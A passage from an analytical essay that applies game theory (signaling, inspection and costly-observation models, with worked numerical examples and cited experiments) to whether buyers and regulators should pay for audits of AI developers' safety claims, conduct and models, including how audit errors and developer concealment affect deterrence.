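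Unlike the breakfast game, this one still has an equilibrium in which the follower never looks. If both firms expect normal output, the follower has nothing to find out, and the leader has no reason to raise its output when nobody will see it. The follower gets 6 in this equilibrium instead of about 2. A low price therefore makes checking possible but not inevitable, and the party that would have to pay for it may prefer the equilibrium without it.

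*An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Vardy, 2004) tested such games with human players. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the leader's advantage survived when observation was cheap and disappeared when it was expensive. This fits the mixed equilibrium at low costs and suggests that a cost alone doesn't stop people from looking. But the players were leaders and followers in an abstract game, so the result is only indirect evidence about buyers deciding whether to commission an audit.

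### When even a tiny price ends checking

Bearman's theorem and Vardy's result both assume that the player who moves first chooses from a finite list. A player with two options can be exactly indifferent between them, and a mixed equilibrium depends on that indifference. But many real decisions, such as how many hours to spend on testing, are matters of degree.

Morgan and Vardy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, show that this can change the answer. In their contests, two rivals such as lobbying groups spend money to win a prize, and the second can pay to see how much the first has spent. Whether or not the second rival sees it, the first rival's expected profit rises with its spending up to a single peak and then falls. Both profit curves bend downwards throughout, so any average of them also bends downwards and has a single peak.

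However often the second rival looks at the first's spending, the first has exactly one best level and no reason to vary it. The second can work out that level without looking, so it won't pay any price, however small, to see it.

People will still pay a small cost to check if checking reveals a result rather than the effort behind it. Morgan and Vardy call this kind of competition a tournament and compare it to the long jump, where the second athlete sees how far the first one jumped but not how hard she tried. Luck also affects the distance, so the second athlete learns something from it even if she already knows how hard her rival tries. In their model, the first mover keeps the full advantage of moving first if the cost of checking is low enough.

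If testing effort resembles spending in a contest, a buyer who can predict how much a developer tests won't pay to verify the amount. The buyer might still pay to learn how the model behaves, because the same amount of testing can produce a safe model or a dangerous one.

Few buyers could predict a developer's testing that precisely. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that even the slightest doubt about the other side's rationality, preferences or beliefs gives information about its conduct some value, provided that different conduct would call for a different response. But a check is worth buying only if that value exceeds its price. In the hospital example, the group would have to think there was more than a 0.5% chance that a given developer had skipped its tests.

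The doubt can also come from honest mistakes. If 1% of developers left out tests by accident, the group would audit every time, and developers tempted to skip tests on purpose would know they would be caught.

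## Does an AI audit examine the developer's claim, its conduct or its model?

Whether an audit is worth the fee depends on what the auditor examines, because a developer that runs every test can still release a dangerous model.

Take the earlier example of a claim, "We ran these tests on this version before release, and it stayed below this threshold." An auditor could look at three things:

- the claim itself, meaning what the developer published;
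- the developer's conduct, meaning whether staff ran those tests on that version and kept the safeguards they promised;
- the model, meaning whether it is in fact too dangerous to release.

Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit covers a company's claims, practices and systems. The no-information argument can rule out paying to check conduct, but it applies much less to checking the claim or the model.

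### Anyone can read the claim

In Bearman's *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, the receiver pays to see the sender's message. In the breakfast game as Denti solves it, Bob pays to see what Ann ate and can't investigate anything else. If we apply these models literally to AI, the message is the developer's published safety claim, and the conclusion is that a hospital won't pay to find out whether a developer has published one. That is true but unimportant, because the hospital can check the developer's website for free.

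Free observation also brings back the threats that costly observation removed. Bob's threat to duel beer drinkers failed because he wouldn't pay to identify them. A buyer who avoids developers that make no safety claim can identify them in a minute, so a developer with doubts about its model has a reason to publish the claim anyway. All types can keep publishing the same claim, and Denti's argument does not rule out this pooling equilibrium.

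A developer with a dangerous model can publish a claim about as easily as a developer with a safe one, unless the law attaches some liability to it. By contrast, if Ann is a wimp, she gives up the breakfast she prefers when she orders beer. The closest thing in AI to Ann's breakfast is safety work, which takes time and money and which buyers can't see without help. To verify a claim, an auditor has to examine the developer's records or the model.

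### Conduct as an inspection game

If the hospital group is certain that a developer kept its promises, it won't pay anything to confirm this. But it's hard to stay certain when the developer can gain by breaking a promise. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule.

This example illustrates how much doubt is needed to keep audits going. In units of $100,000, an audit costs c = 5, and the group loses L = 1,000 if it accepts a developer that broke its promises. The developer gains g = 20 by breaking them, perhaps through an earlier release. If an audit exposes the breach, the developer keeps that gain but incurs a penalty of F = 100 in damages and lost business. Suppose that every developer faces this temptation, audits never err, and neither side sees the other's choice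 before making its own.

| Developer's choice | Group audits | Group accepts without an audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its promises | Developer 0, group −5 | Developer 0, group 0 |
| Breaks its promises | Developer −80, group −5 | Developer 20, group −1,000 |

No fixed pattern can last, for the same reason as on the trams. Let a be the probability of an audit. A developer that breaks its promises gets 20 − 100a on average, and one that keeps them gets 0. Developers will sometimes break their promises and sometimes keep them only if these two payoffs are equal, so a = g/F = 20/100 = 20%.

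The same break-even rule as before gives the probability q that a developer breaks its promises. The group will audit some developers but not others only if q equals the fee c divided by the loss L, which is 0.5%.

In 1,000 purchases, 5 developers break their promises and the group pays for 200 audits, which on average catch one of the five. The other 199 audits find nothing wrong. Without the audits, every developer would break its promises, though someone reading the reports might well decide that the audits were a waste of money.

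The same two formulas apply to the breakfast game, but there only wimps are tempted. Only one Ann in ten is a wimp, so Bob stops looking once the fee exceeds 0.1. When every developer is tempted, auditing remains worthwhile until the fee approaches the whole loss of 1,000.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so a larger penalty for developers lowers the audit rate without changing how often they break their promises. If the penalty F doubles to 200, the audit rate falls to 10%, but developers still break their promises 0.5% of the time. The group audits less because the larger penalty deters developers with fewer audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect in a game between an AI "solver" and an auditor, and uses its usual name, the "paradox of penalties".

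According to the same paper, laboratory experiments have found that higher penalties reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but that offenders respond to penalties more than it predicts. So a regulator probably shouldn't assume that raising fines has no effect on conduct.

Game theorists began studying inspection in the 1960s, in work on arms control. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), also covers applications to auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance. A recent application to AI concerns machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their records.

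In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), an AI operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data while an auditor chooses how many inspections to make, and neither sees the other's choice first. Removing data makes the model less useful, so the operator has an incentive to remove too little. If the auditor catches it, the operator pays a fine and has to remove the data after all, which makes the model less useful. The auditor differs somewhat from the hospital group because its own payoff includes the level of compliance as well as a budget surplus.

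Certainty about a developer's conduct also goes out of date. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test last March, but a developer that promises to keep a safeguard in place has to do so every day. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when these stop being true. A buyer who was rightly certain in March may have a reason to check again in June.

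The 0.5% figure depends on how harmful a breach is. If most skipped tests would have found nothing, the group might lose only 100 on average by accepting a developer that skipped them. It would then tolerate a breach rate of 5%. If the group could commit in advance to auditing slightly more than 20% of developers, no developer would gain by breaking a promise, but here the group decides each time whether to audit.

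### What it is worth to test the model

Now suppose the hospital group has no doubts about conduct, because it knows that all five developers ran every test they promised. All five also publish the same claim. The group still thinks each model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, because the promised tests might have missed something.

Let p be that chance, and let the group face the same losses as the regulator did: L = 1,000 for accepting an unsafe model and K = 100 for refusing a safe one. Without an audit, accepting loses pL = 50 on average and refusing loses (1 − p)K = 95, so the group accepts. An audit that is never wrong would let it accept every safe model and refuse every unsafe one, so it would lose nothing apart from the fee. The audit is therefore worth whichever of the two losses is smaller:

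value of an error-free audit = min(pL, (1 − p)K) = min(50, 95) = 50.

The fee is 5, so the group should pay for the audit, even though it thinks there is a 95% chance that the auditor will confirm what the developer said.

| Chance that the model is unsafe | Average loss from accepting | Average loss from refusing | Value of an error-free audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | 99.9 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.5 | 5 |
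| 5% | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| 9.1% (one in eleven) | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 95% | 950 | 5 | 5 |
| 99% | 990 | 1 | 1 |

At a fee of 5, the audit is worth buying when the chance is between 0.5% and 95%. It is worth most at one in eleven (about 9%), where the group can't tell whether accepting or refusing the model is better. Below 0.5%, the group is confident enough to accept the model without an audit, and above 95% it refuses the model without one.

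This is consistent with Denti, whose general model also lets Bob investigate Ann's type. If everyone has quiche, Bob is certain that Ann didn't have beer, but he thinks there is a 10% chance that she is a wimp. Suppose a private investigator could tell him her type. Either mistake would lower Bob's payoff by 1, so the formula gives this information a value of min(0.1, 0.9) = 0.1. He would hire the investigator for any price below 0.1, but he would still pay the roommate nothing.

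### Employers who can test their applicants

The hiring model in *Signaling versus Auditing* by Bester, Lang and Li (2021) is closer to an audit of an AI model than the breakfast game is. Employers see every applicant's education for free and can pay to learn the applicant's actual productivity, but they can't commit to doing so. More productive workers acquire education more easily and may use it to stand out. Education corresponds to an AI developer's public claim, and productivity to the hidden quality of its product.

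Suppose a productive worker produces 200, a less productive one produces 100, and a test that tells them apart costs 9 per applicant. Employers compete for productive workers, so they offer the highest wage that doesn't lose them money. If 80% of applicants are productive, an employer that hires everyone can pay 180, the average output. An employer that tests applicants and hires only the productive ones spends 9 ÷ 0.8 = 11.25 on tests for each person it hires, so it can pay 188.75 and outbid the employer that doesn't test.

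Testing is worthwhile when it costs less than μ(1 − μ) times the difference in output, where μ is the share of applicants who are productive. In this example, that means μ is between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, employers are already confident enough about whether an applicant is productive that they don't test. If testing cost more than 25, a quarter of the difference in output, employers wouldn't test at any value of μ.

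If education perfectly separated the two types of worker, the share of productive workers at each level of education would be 0 or 1, and testing would be pointless. So, as Bester and colleagues put it, auditing "is always associated with (partial) pooling of worker types". Pooling is partial when only some workers of one type behave like the other type.

This is the opposite of the lesson from the breakfast game, where Bob has no reason to ask about breakfast when everyone has quiche. An employer who can't tell good workers from bad has a strong reason to ask which is which. The hospital group is in the employer's position, because five identical safety claims leave it as unsure about the five models as it was before reading them.

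The earlier version of the paper, *Signaling versus Costly Information Acquisition* (2018), gives formulas for how often employers test and how many workers bluff. Suppose there are 90 productive workers and 90 less productive ones, and a worker who fails a test takes a job that pays 100 but loses 30 through the delay. All the productive workers then apply for jobs that pay 190, without getting any education, and 10 of the less productive workers bluff by applying too. The other 80 take jobs that pay 100. Employers test 75% of the applicants for the higher-paid jobs. A bluffer therefore gets 190 a quarter of the time and 70 otherwise, which averages 100, the same as a less productive worker gets without bluffing.

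The share of bluffers among applicants follows the same inspection formula. It is the cost of a test (9) divided by the employer's loss from hiring a bluffer at 190 (90), or 10%. As the cost of a test falls towards zero, bluffers become rarer, but employers don't test less. In this example, the testing rate rises slightly, towards 77%.

Bester and colleagues had to rule out another equilibrium to reach this one. However cheap testing is, productive workers could buy so much education that less productive workers wouldn't imitate them, and employers would have no reason to test. The paper excludes this outcome, when testing is cheap enough, by restricting what employers may believe about a worker with an unexpected level of education. Those beliefs matter because employers can see education without paying to. If anyone can publish the same claim at the same cost, AI developers have no obvious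 equivalent of education, so telling them apart depends more on audits.

### Learning something that changes no decision

A buyer who is certain of a developer's conduct learns nothing from an audit of it, and even when an audit does give a buyer a lot of new information, the buyer may have no use for it.

Suppose the hospital group can commission a limited study of a model that it thinks has a 5% chance of being unsafe. The study is equally likely to raise that estimate to 8% or lower it to 2%. The group would learn something, but the study would be worth nothing to it, because both estimates are below one in eleven and it would accept the model either way.

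A different study might have a 30% chance of raising the estimate to 12% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 2%. At 12%, accepting the model would lose 120 on average and refusing it would lose 88, so the group would refuse and save 32. A 30% chance of saving 32 makes the study worth 9.6, about twice the usual fee. The two studies differ in value only because bad news from this one would stop the purchase.

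The value of an AI audit therefore depends on what the reader of the report can do. A hospital with only one possible supplier might accept the model whatever the auditor found. A regulator that cannot block a release may be in a similar position.

Users who can respond to an audit in more ways can use more of its findings. An insurer that sets premiums in proportion to risk would charge more for an 8% risk than for a 2% risk, so it would pay for the study that the hospital should turn down. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers lack the standardised data they need to price the risks of frontier AI, and argue that audits could supply it. The developer can also repair the fault before release, which no buyer can do.

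### When the developer doesn't know either

Unlike Ann, who knows whether she is a wimp, a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues attribute the shortcomings of internal testing mainly to developers' incentives and their limited ability to understand the risks of their own systems. A theory about informed senders may therefore not tell us much about such companies.

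If no developer knows whether its model is safe, developers make identical claims because they are equally ignorant, not because they are hiding anything. This is a good reason not to treat the published claim as a signal, but it doesn't change the value of testing the model. That value, min(pL, (1 − p)K), depends on the buyer's uncertainty and losses, not on whether the developer could have supplied the answer.

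Model audits may even be easier to sustain when developers don't know whether their own models are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers have unsafe models and know it, and that being refused after an audit harms them. If buyers audited every model, these developers would do better not to offer theirs. Once about 45 had withdrawn, only 0.5% of the models on offer would be unsafe, and an audit would be worth no more than its fee. Buyers would then audit only some models, just as employers test only some applicants. If developers don't know which models are unsafe, they can't withdraw them, so the chance that a model is unsafe stays at 5% and each audit remains worth 50.

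A developer can usually learn more about its model by paying for more tests. In *Signaling Covertly Acquired Information*, Ekmekci and Kos (2020) studied a sender who can pay to learn its type before it signals. They found that the sender won't pay if the receiver can see whether it has paid.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to a buyer, who pays its expected value. A seller who tests the product and reveals the result gets 0 or 100, which averages 50. If the buyer can see that the seller hasn't tested it, the seller gets 50 for certain and saves the cost of the test.

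The result changes if the sender can learn its type in secret. If the information is cheap enough, the sender buys it and signals when the news is good, at least in the equilibrium that survives the paper's test for reasonable behaviour. The signal must be expensive enough to deter both senders who got bad news and senders who never checked. A safety claim that costs nothing to publish can't do this, because a developer that has run no tests can publish it too.

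Sales of AI models don't quite fit these assumptions, because a hospital group either buys or doesn't. If the group thinks an untested model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, it buys anyway, so a public test can only reduce the developer's chance of a sale. If the group puts the chance at 15%, it refuses untested models, and a public test gives the developer an 85% chance of a sale it would otherwise miss. The assumptions also leave out another reason for developers to test, since they can fix the problems they find.

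The result still bears on audits of conduct. An auditor who reports whether a developer ran its tests makes that choice visible. In Ekmekci and Kos's model, this removes the reason to test, because the receiver treats a sender who hasn't checked as average. A developer that has promised to test can still have a reason to do so if breaking the promise carries a penalty. In the inspection game the penalty is 100 and the gain from skipping tests is 20, so a one-in-five chance of an audit is enough to make testing worthwhile.

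## Do error-prone reports make checking more or less worthwhile?

The auditors in the examples so far never made mistakes, but real auditors miss problems and raise alarms about developers that did nothing wrong. Nobody can know in advance what a fallible auditor will report. This doesn't solve the puzzle, because an unpredictable report can still be uninformative. A hospital group that is certain a developer kept its promises would attribute any alarm to auditor error and buy anyway, so it would ignore the audit even if it were free.

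### Why a follower who is certain ignores the evidence

In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) applied this reasoning to games between a leader and a follower. The follower sees the leader's move without paying, but occasionally sees the wrong move. Bagwell found that "even a slight amount of noise" of this sort eliminates the advantage of moving first.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example. If we read it as two firms choosing their output, each cell gives the leader's profit, then the follower's.

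| Leader's output | Follower's output is low | Follower's output is normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Normal | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more from normal output than from high output, whatever the follower does. But it earns 2 more when the follower keeps its output low, and the follower does that only if it thinks the leader's output is high. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader chooses high output and earns 5, instead of the 4 it would earn from normal output.

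Suppose the follower's report is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader chose high output will treat a report of normal output as an error and keep its own output low. The leader can then earn 6 by switching to normal output, so the follower's certainty is unjustified. A follower who is certain that the leader chose normal output will ignore any report of high output, so the leader has no reason to raise its output. The second case is the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises, and both firms behave as if the follower saw nothing.

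### The replies to Bagwell

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this result depends on ruling out randomisation. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the one with perfect observation.

With 1% errors, the leader chooses high output 99% of the time, or in 9,900 of 10,000 games. The follower wrongly reads "normal" in 99 of those. The leader chooses normal output in the other 100 games, and the follower correctly reads "normal" in 99 of them. A report of normal output is therefore equally likely to be true or false, so the follower does equally well with either response. It responds to that report with normal output 51% of the time, which is just enough to make the leader indifferent between high and normal output. The leader earns 4.99 on average, almost the full 5.

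Turocy calculates that this equilibrium requires a report that is right at least 75% of the time. (A report that was wrong 75% of the time would work equally well, since the follower could reverse it.) By choosing high output, the leader gives up 1 for a chance at a response worth 2, so high output has to raise the chance of that response by at least 50 percentage points. A report that is 75% accurate will read "high" 75% of the time after high output and 25% of the time after normal output, a difference of exactly 50 points.

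*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to cover games with many leaders and followers. It showed that, except in games with coincidental ties, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives when observation is slightly noisy. The proof relies on a non-zero index, as does the later proof in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*.

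In *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, Maggi (1999) gave the leader private information, which could be its production costs. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain, the follower then knows how each type of leader behaves but not which type it faces, so it can learn something from even an unreliable report, without anyone having to randomise. With a little noise, outcomes stay close to those under perfect observation, except possibly where different types of leader choose the same action. A buyer who thinks that some developers can afford careful testing and others can't is in a similar position. The report is useless again if the buyer is sure that they all test carefully anyway.

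A report that sometimes fails to arrive weakens deterrence less than one that is sometimes wrong. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example of two firms, the follower either sees the leader's output perfectly or knows that it has seen nothing. If it sees the output at least three-quarters of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the leader always chooses high output. The follower can't dismiss what it sees as an error, so a leader that chose a different output would usually be worse off. By the same reasoning, an auditor who sometimes writes "we could not determine this" may deter more than one who always gives an answer and is sometimes wrong.

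The second mover may also be able to pay for a more accurate signal. In the contests described earlier, a second mover who could predict the first mover's spending wouldn't pay anything to see it. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second mover choose how precise a signal to buy. This version has a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of moving first.

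None of these replies removes Bagwell's equilibrium from the original example, so theorists have disagreed about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose between equilibria selects the mixed one. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Oechssler and Schlag (2000) found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied led to Bagwell's outcome.

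### What players did with unreliable reports

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran a similar game with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They split 120 students into three groups, and each student played five rounds, with a new opponent every time. In one group, followers saw the leader's move. In the other two, the leader put the move in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which decided whether the report on the outside would be true. The chance of a false report was 1% in one group and 10% in the other. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with 10% errors.

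| Chance of a false report | Rounds | Leader commits, follower gives way | Leader doesn't commit, follower doesn't give way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 5 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% | 5 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 61% | 24% |

Followers who read that the leader had committed went against the report in only 16 of 212 cases. If the students had played Bagwell's equilibrium, the last column would show 100% in every row with errors. Leaders learned to rely on followers acting on the report. In the five-round group with 10% errors, 7 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 14 in the last. In the longer session, 9 of 11 committed in each of the last three rounds.

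Oddly, commitment worked slightly better with 1% errors than with none. Huck and Müller suspected that students who could see everything varied their moves out of boredom, while the envelopes kept the others interested. The journal version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

The data fit the mixed equilibrium reasonably well, but they can't test it closely. The equilibrium predicts that 99% of leaders commit when errors are rare and 90% when they are common. In the final rounds, 19 out of 20 and 9 out of 11 did. Few followers received the unfavourable report, the one that resembles an audit alarm. Huck and Müller also told the students the exact error rate and charged them nothing for the report. So the experiment suggests that people don't dismiss a report just because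 it is sometimes wrong, but it doesn't show that they would pay for one.

### What errors do to a test of the model

Suppose an auditor checking models for safety raises an alarm about 80% of unsafe models (the hit rate, s) and 10% of safe ones (the false-alarm rate, f). The hospital group refuses a model after an alarm and accepts it otherwise. As before, p = 5% of models are unsafe, the audit costs c = 5, and the group loses L = 1,000 if it accepts an unsafe model and K = 100 if it refuses a safe one.

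Of 1,000 models, 50 are unsafe. The auditor catches 40 of them, which saves 40,000. The auditor also raises false alarms about 95 of the 950 safe models, which wastes 9,500. The net gain is 30,500, or 30.5 per audit:

value of the audit = psL − (1 − p)fK = 40 − 9.5 = 30.5.

An error-free audit would be worth 50, so the errors reduce the audit's value by about two-fifths. By Blackwell's theorem, errors can never add value, because changing entries at random in a perfect report could produce this one. The audit is still worth six times its fee, even though most of its alarms are false, because the loss from refusing a safe model is only a tenth of the loss from accepting an unsafe one.

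The group should act on an alarm only if psL is at least (1 − p)fK, which means that p must be at least

fK / (sL + fK) = 10/810, or about 1.2%.

Below that level, the group would accept the model even after an alarm, so the audit is worthless at any price. To repay its fee as well, the audit needs p to be at least

(c + fK) / (sL + fK) = 15/810, or about 1.9%.

Errors matter even more when the group thinks the chance that a model is unsafe is above one in eleven. It then refuses unaudited models, so an audit helps only if a clean report can persuade it to accept one. The audit's value is (1 − p)(1 − f)K − p(1 − s)L, the gain from accepting safe models minus the loss from accepting unsafe ones that the audit misses.

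| Chance that the model is unsafe | Value of an error-free audit | Value with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 19 | 5 |
| 5% | 50 | 30.5 |
| 9.1% (one in eleven) | 90.9 | 63.6 |
| 20% | 80 | 32 |
| 30% | 70 | 3 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 |

An error-free audit was worth its fee for any p between 0.5% and 95%. With these errors, an audit is worth its fee only for p between 1.9% and 29%. An auditor who misses one unsafe model in five can't reassure a buyer who thinks the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous.

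If the group could pay to improve the audit, it should reduce false alarms first. Cutting f by one percentage point is worth 0.95 per audit, compared with 0.5 for raising s by one point. Reducing false alarms also comes first for any other buyer who would accept the model without an audit, because such a buyer has already judged that refusing everything would be worse than accepting everything.

### What errors do to an audit of conduct

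When an audit checks the developer's conduct, the developer can respond to the audit's errors. Suppose this audit has the same error rates. A developer gains g = 20 by breaking its promises and pays a penalty of F = 100 after any alarm, true or false. The group either accepts the developer without an audit or audits and refuses the developer if there is an alarm. Refusing a developer that kept its promises wastes K = 100.

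Let q again be the chance that a developer breaks its promises. An audit saves the group qsL by catching breaches and loses it (1 − q)fK through false alarms. As before, the difference has to equal the fee in equilibrium, which gives

q = (c + fK) / (sL + fK) = 15/810, or 1.85%.

The breach rate of 1.85% equals the threshold above which an audit of the model repaid its fee, but here it results from the developers' own choices. With error-free audits, the rate was 0.5%, so the errors almost quadruple it. The group's average loss per purchase rises from $500,000 to $1.85 million.

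If a is again the chance of an audit, a developer that breaks its promises gets g − asF on average. One that keeps them still faces false alarms and gets −afF. These are equal when

a = g / ((s − f)F) = 20/70, or 28.6%.

Each audit deters less when reports can be wrong, because keeping promises no longer guarantees a clean report. The group therefore audits more often than the 20% it needed when audits were perfect. In 1,000 purchases, it pays for 286 audits, which catch about 4 of the 18 or 19 breaches and raise about 28 false alarms.

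Errors in reports make an audit of a given model less valuable, but they make audits of conduct more frequent because more developers misbehave. Auditors then have more to find, and it takes more audits to deter misconduct.

Cheaper audits can't undo this, because as the fee falls towards zero, q falls only to fK/(sL + fK), which is 1.23%. If fewer developers than that broke their promises, acting on an alarm would do more harm than good on average. The group would then ignore alarms, and developers would notice and break their promises more often. With perfect audits, a low enough fee could bring the breach rate arbitrarily close to zero.

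| Change to the audit | Developers that break their promises | Developers the group audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (s = 0.8, f = 0.1, fee of 5) | 1.85% | 28.6% |
| Half the fee | 1.54% | 28.6% |
| A fee close to zero | 1.23% | 28.6% |
| Half the false alarms (f = 0.05) | 1.24% | 26.7% |
| No missed breaches (s = 1) | 1.49% | 22.2% |
| No errors at all | 0.50% | 20.0% |

Halving the false-alarm rate helps about as much as making the audit free. It cuts the average waste from false alarms, fK, from 10 to 5, and the audit fee, which enters the formula in the same way, is also 5.

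The two formulas also reproduce the mixed equilibrium in Bagwell's example, where the report is free and wrong 1% of the time, and the follower loses 1 by misjudging the leader in either direction. With c = 0, s = 0.99, f = 0.01 and L = K = 1, the breach rate (how often the leader chooses normal output) is 1%. The leader gains 1 by choosing normal output and loses 2 if the follower reacts, so the follower must act on 1/(0.98 × 2) = 51% of unfavourable reports.

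The auditor's mistakes cost each developer that keeps its promises an average of afF = 2.86, or $286,000, per sale. A larger penalty doesn't change this figure, because the group then audits less often and the two effects cancel.

### Unknown error rates, second opinions and milder responses

These results assume that everyone knows s and f, that errors are independent across audits, and that the group makes a single decision to accept or refuse.

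A buyer who tests a model loses little by not knowing the error rates exactly. The value formula is linear in s and f, so a buyer who thinks f is equally likely to be 0 or 20% can use 10%. Being wrong about the average is more serious. With p at 5% and s at 80%, the audit is no longer worth its fee once f exceeds 37%. With p still at 5% and f at 10%, it is no longer worth its fee once s falls below 29%. In an audit of conduct, developers' beliefs matter too, because more of them will take the risk if they underestimate how much the auditor catches.

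A second audit is valuable when the auditors' errors are independent. Suppose the group hires another auditor after every alarm and refuses the developer only if both raise one. Together they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of audited breaches and wrongly flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of audited developers that kept their promises. If the penalty also requires both alarms, the breach rate falls from 1.85% to about 1.0%, even after counting the extra fees. That is lower than a single free audit could achieve. The group has to audit about 32% of developers, slightly more than before, because a breach is less likely to trigger two alarms than one.

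If both auditors work from the same test logs and the logs are misleading, they will probably make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the second audit always repeats the first one's result, so the group pays for a second audit and learns nothing new from it.

Several buyers can also share a report. If ten hospital groups split the fee, each pays 0.5, and the breach rate falls to 1.3%. Sharing the fee can't bring the rate below 1.23%, because each group still wastes 100 after a false alarm.

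A less drastic response to alarms would help more. Suppose the group pauses the purchase and asks for an explanation, and an innocent developer can clear itself, so that a false alarm costs the group 10 instead of 100. If the pause still prevents the whole loss from a real breach, q falls to 6/801, or 0.75%. How much the group can reduce breaches therefore depends on how much false alarms cost it as well as how often they occur.

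### When the developer can influence the errors

The noise in Bagwell's game comes from chance and the leader can't change it, but a developer can hide evidence from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues expect intentional concealment to get past the cheapest level of AI audit, so auditors may catch deliberate breaches far less often than honest mistakes.

Suppose a developer that skips its tests can also alter its records at no cost to hide this, which cuts s from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves f at 0.1. The breach rate doubles to 3.7%, and the group has to audit 67% of developers. If concealment lowers s to 0.3, the group has to audit every developer. If s falls below 0.3, even auditing every developer fails to deter breaches, because s − f is less than g/F and the extra risk of a penalty no longer outweighs the gain from a breach. This threshold is equivalent to the 75% accuracy that Bagwell's example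 requires. A larger penalty would restore deterrence, but only if s stays above f, meaning that a breach is still more likely than good conduct to raise an alarm.

An audit of the model itself keeps more of its value. When s is 0.4, it is still worth 10.5, twice its fee, because the group gains from every unsafe model the auditor catches, whether or not audits deter developers.

Honest developers can make false alarms rarer, for instance by keeping clearer records. Suppose this cut a compliant developer's risk of a false alarm from 10% to 2%. At an audit rate of 28.6%, the developer would save 2.29, or $229,000, per sale, giving it good reason to keep them. If every compliant developer kept such records and the hit rate stayed at 80%, the breach rate would fall to 0.9%.

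A developer that pays the auditor may be able to influence both error rates. If the auditor wants repeat business and quietly drops half of all alarms, true and false alike, s falls to 0.4 and f to 0.05. A user who judged this auditor only by complaints from wrongly accused developers would think the audits had improved, but the breach rate rises to 2.5%, and the group has to audit 57% of developers to keep it there.

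## What should an auditor believe after a finding nobody expected?

Suppose again that 5 of 100 developers have unsafe models and that all 100 are expected to publish a safety claim. If one stays silent, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for the chance that its model is unsafe, so that chance could be anything.

Assuming that developers occasionally forget to publish doesn't fill the gap, because the answer depends on how often unsafe developers forget relative to safe ones. Nobody has data on that ratio, since neither kind of developer ever stays silent. Suppose a safe developer forgets one time in a million. If unsafe developers forget equally often, a silent developer has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and the hospital group should buy. If they forget ten times as often, the chance is 34%, and the group should refuse. If they forget a tenth as often, it is 0.5%. These three answers stay the same if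 a safe developer forgets only one time in a billion.

### An equilibrium that rests on a suspicion

The group's guess can determine what every developer does. Suppose a developer could publish its full test logs, which the group can't interpret in time for its decision. A sale is worth 50 to any developer. Publishing is worth another 10 to a developer with a safe model, because it attracts good staff. But it costs a developer with an unsafe model 10, because somebody will eventually find the fault and sue.

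| Developer's model | Keeps logs private, group buys | Publishes logs, group buys | Publishes logs, group refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Unsafe | 50 | 40 | −10 |

In one equilibrium, every developer keeps its logs private and the group buys from all of them. This holds because the group would take publication as a sign of danger and refuse to buy from any developer that published. Since none does, the group never finds out that its suspicion is wrong.

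Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion tests such a suspicion in two steps. First, the receiver should rule out any type that could not do better by sending the unexpected message than it does in equilibrium, whichever reasonable response followed. The equilibrium then fails if, once those types are ruled out, any remaining type would be sure to gain by sending the message.

Here, a developer with an unsafe model would get at most 40 by publishing, less than the 50 it already gets, so the group should conclude that any developer that publishes has a safe model, and buy from it. A developer with a safe model would then get 60 by publishing instead of 50, so the equilibrium fails.

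Wolitzky describes the criterion as an implicit speech by the sender: believe that I am one of the types that could gain from this, because otherwise I would have no reason to do it. The lecture's "Stiglitz critique" is that if senders can make such speeches, the game should include the speeches and the conclusions people draw from them. In this example, if the speech works, every developer with a safe model will publish. The group will then refuse silent developers, so a developer with an unsafe model will get nothing by staying silent and 40 by publishing. It will publish too, so publication proves nothing and the speech stops being convincing once the group refuses silent developers.

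The criterion doesn't help with other disclosures. Suppose every developer has left out some minor test and none has said so. Admitting the omission would reduce later damages by 10 for a developer with an unsafe model, but only by 2 for one with a safe model, because it is less likely to face a claim. Both would gain from admitting it if the group still bought, so the group can't rule out either type.

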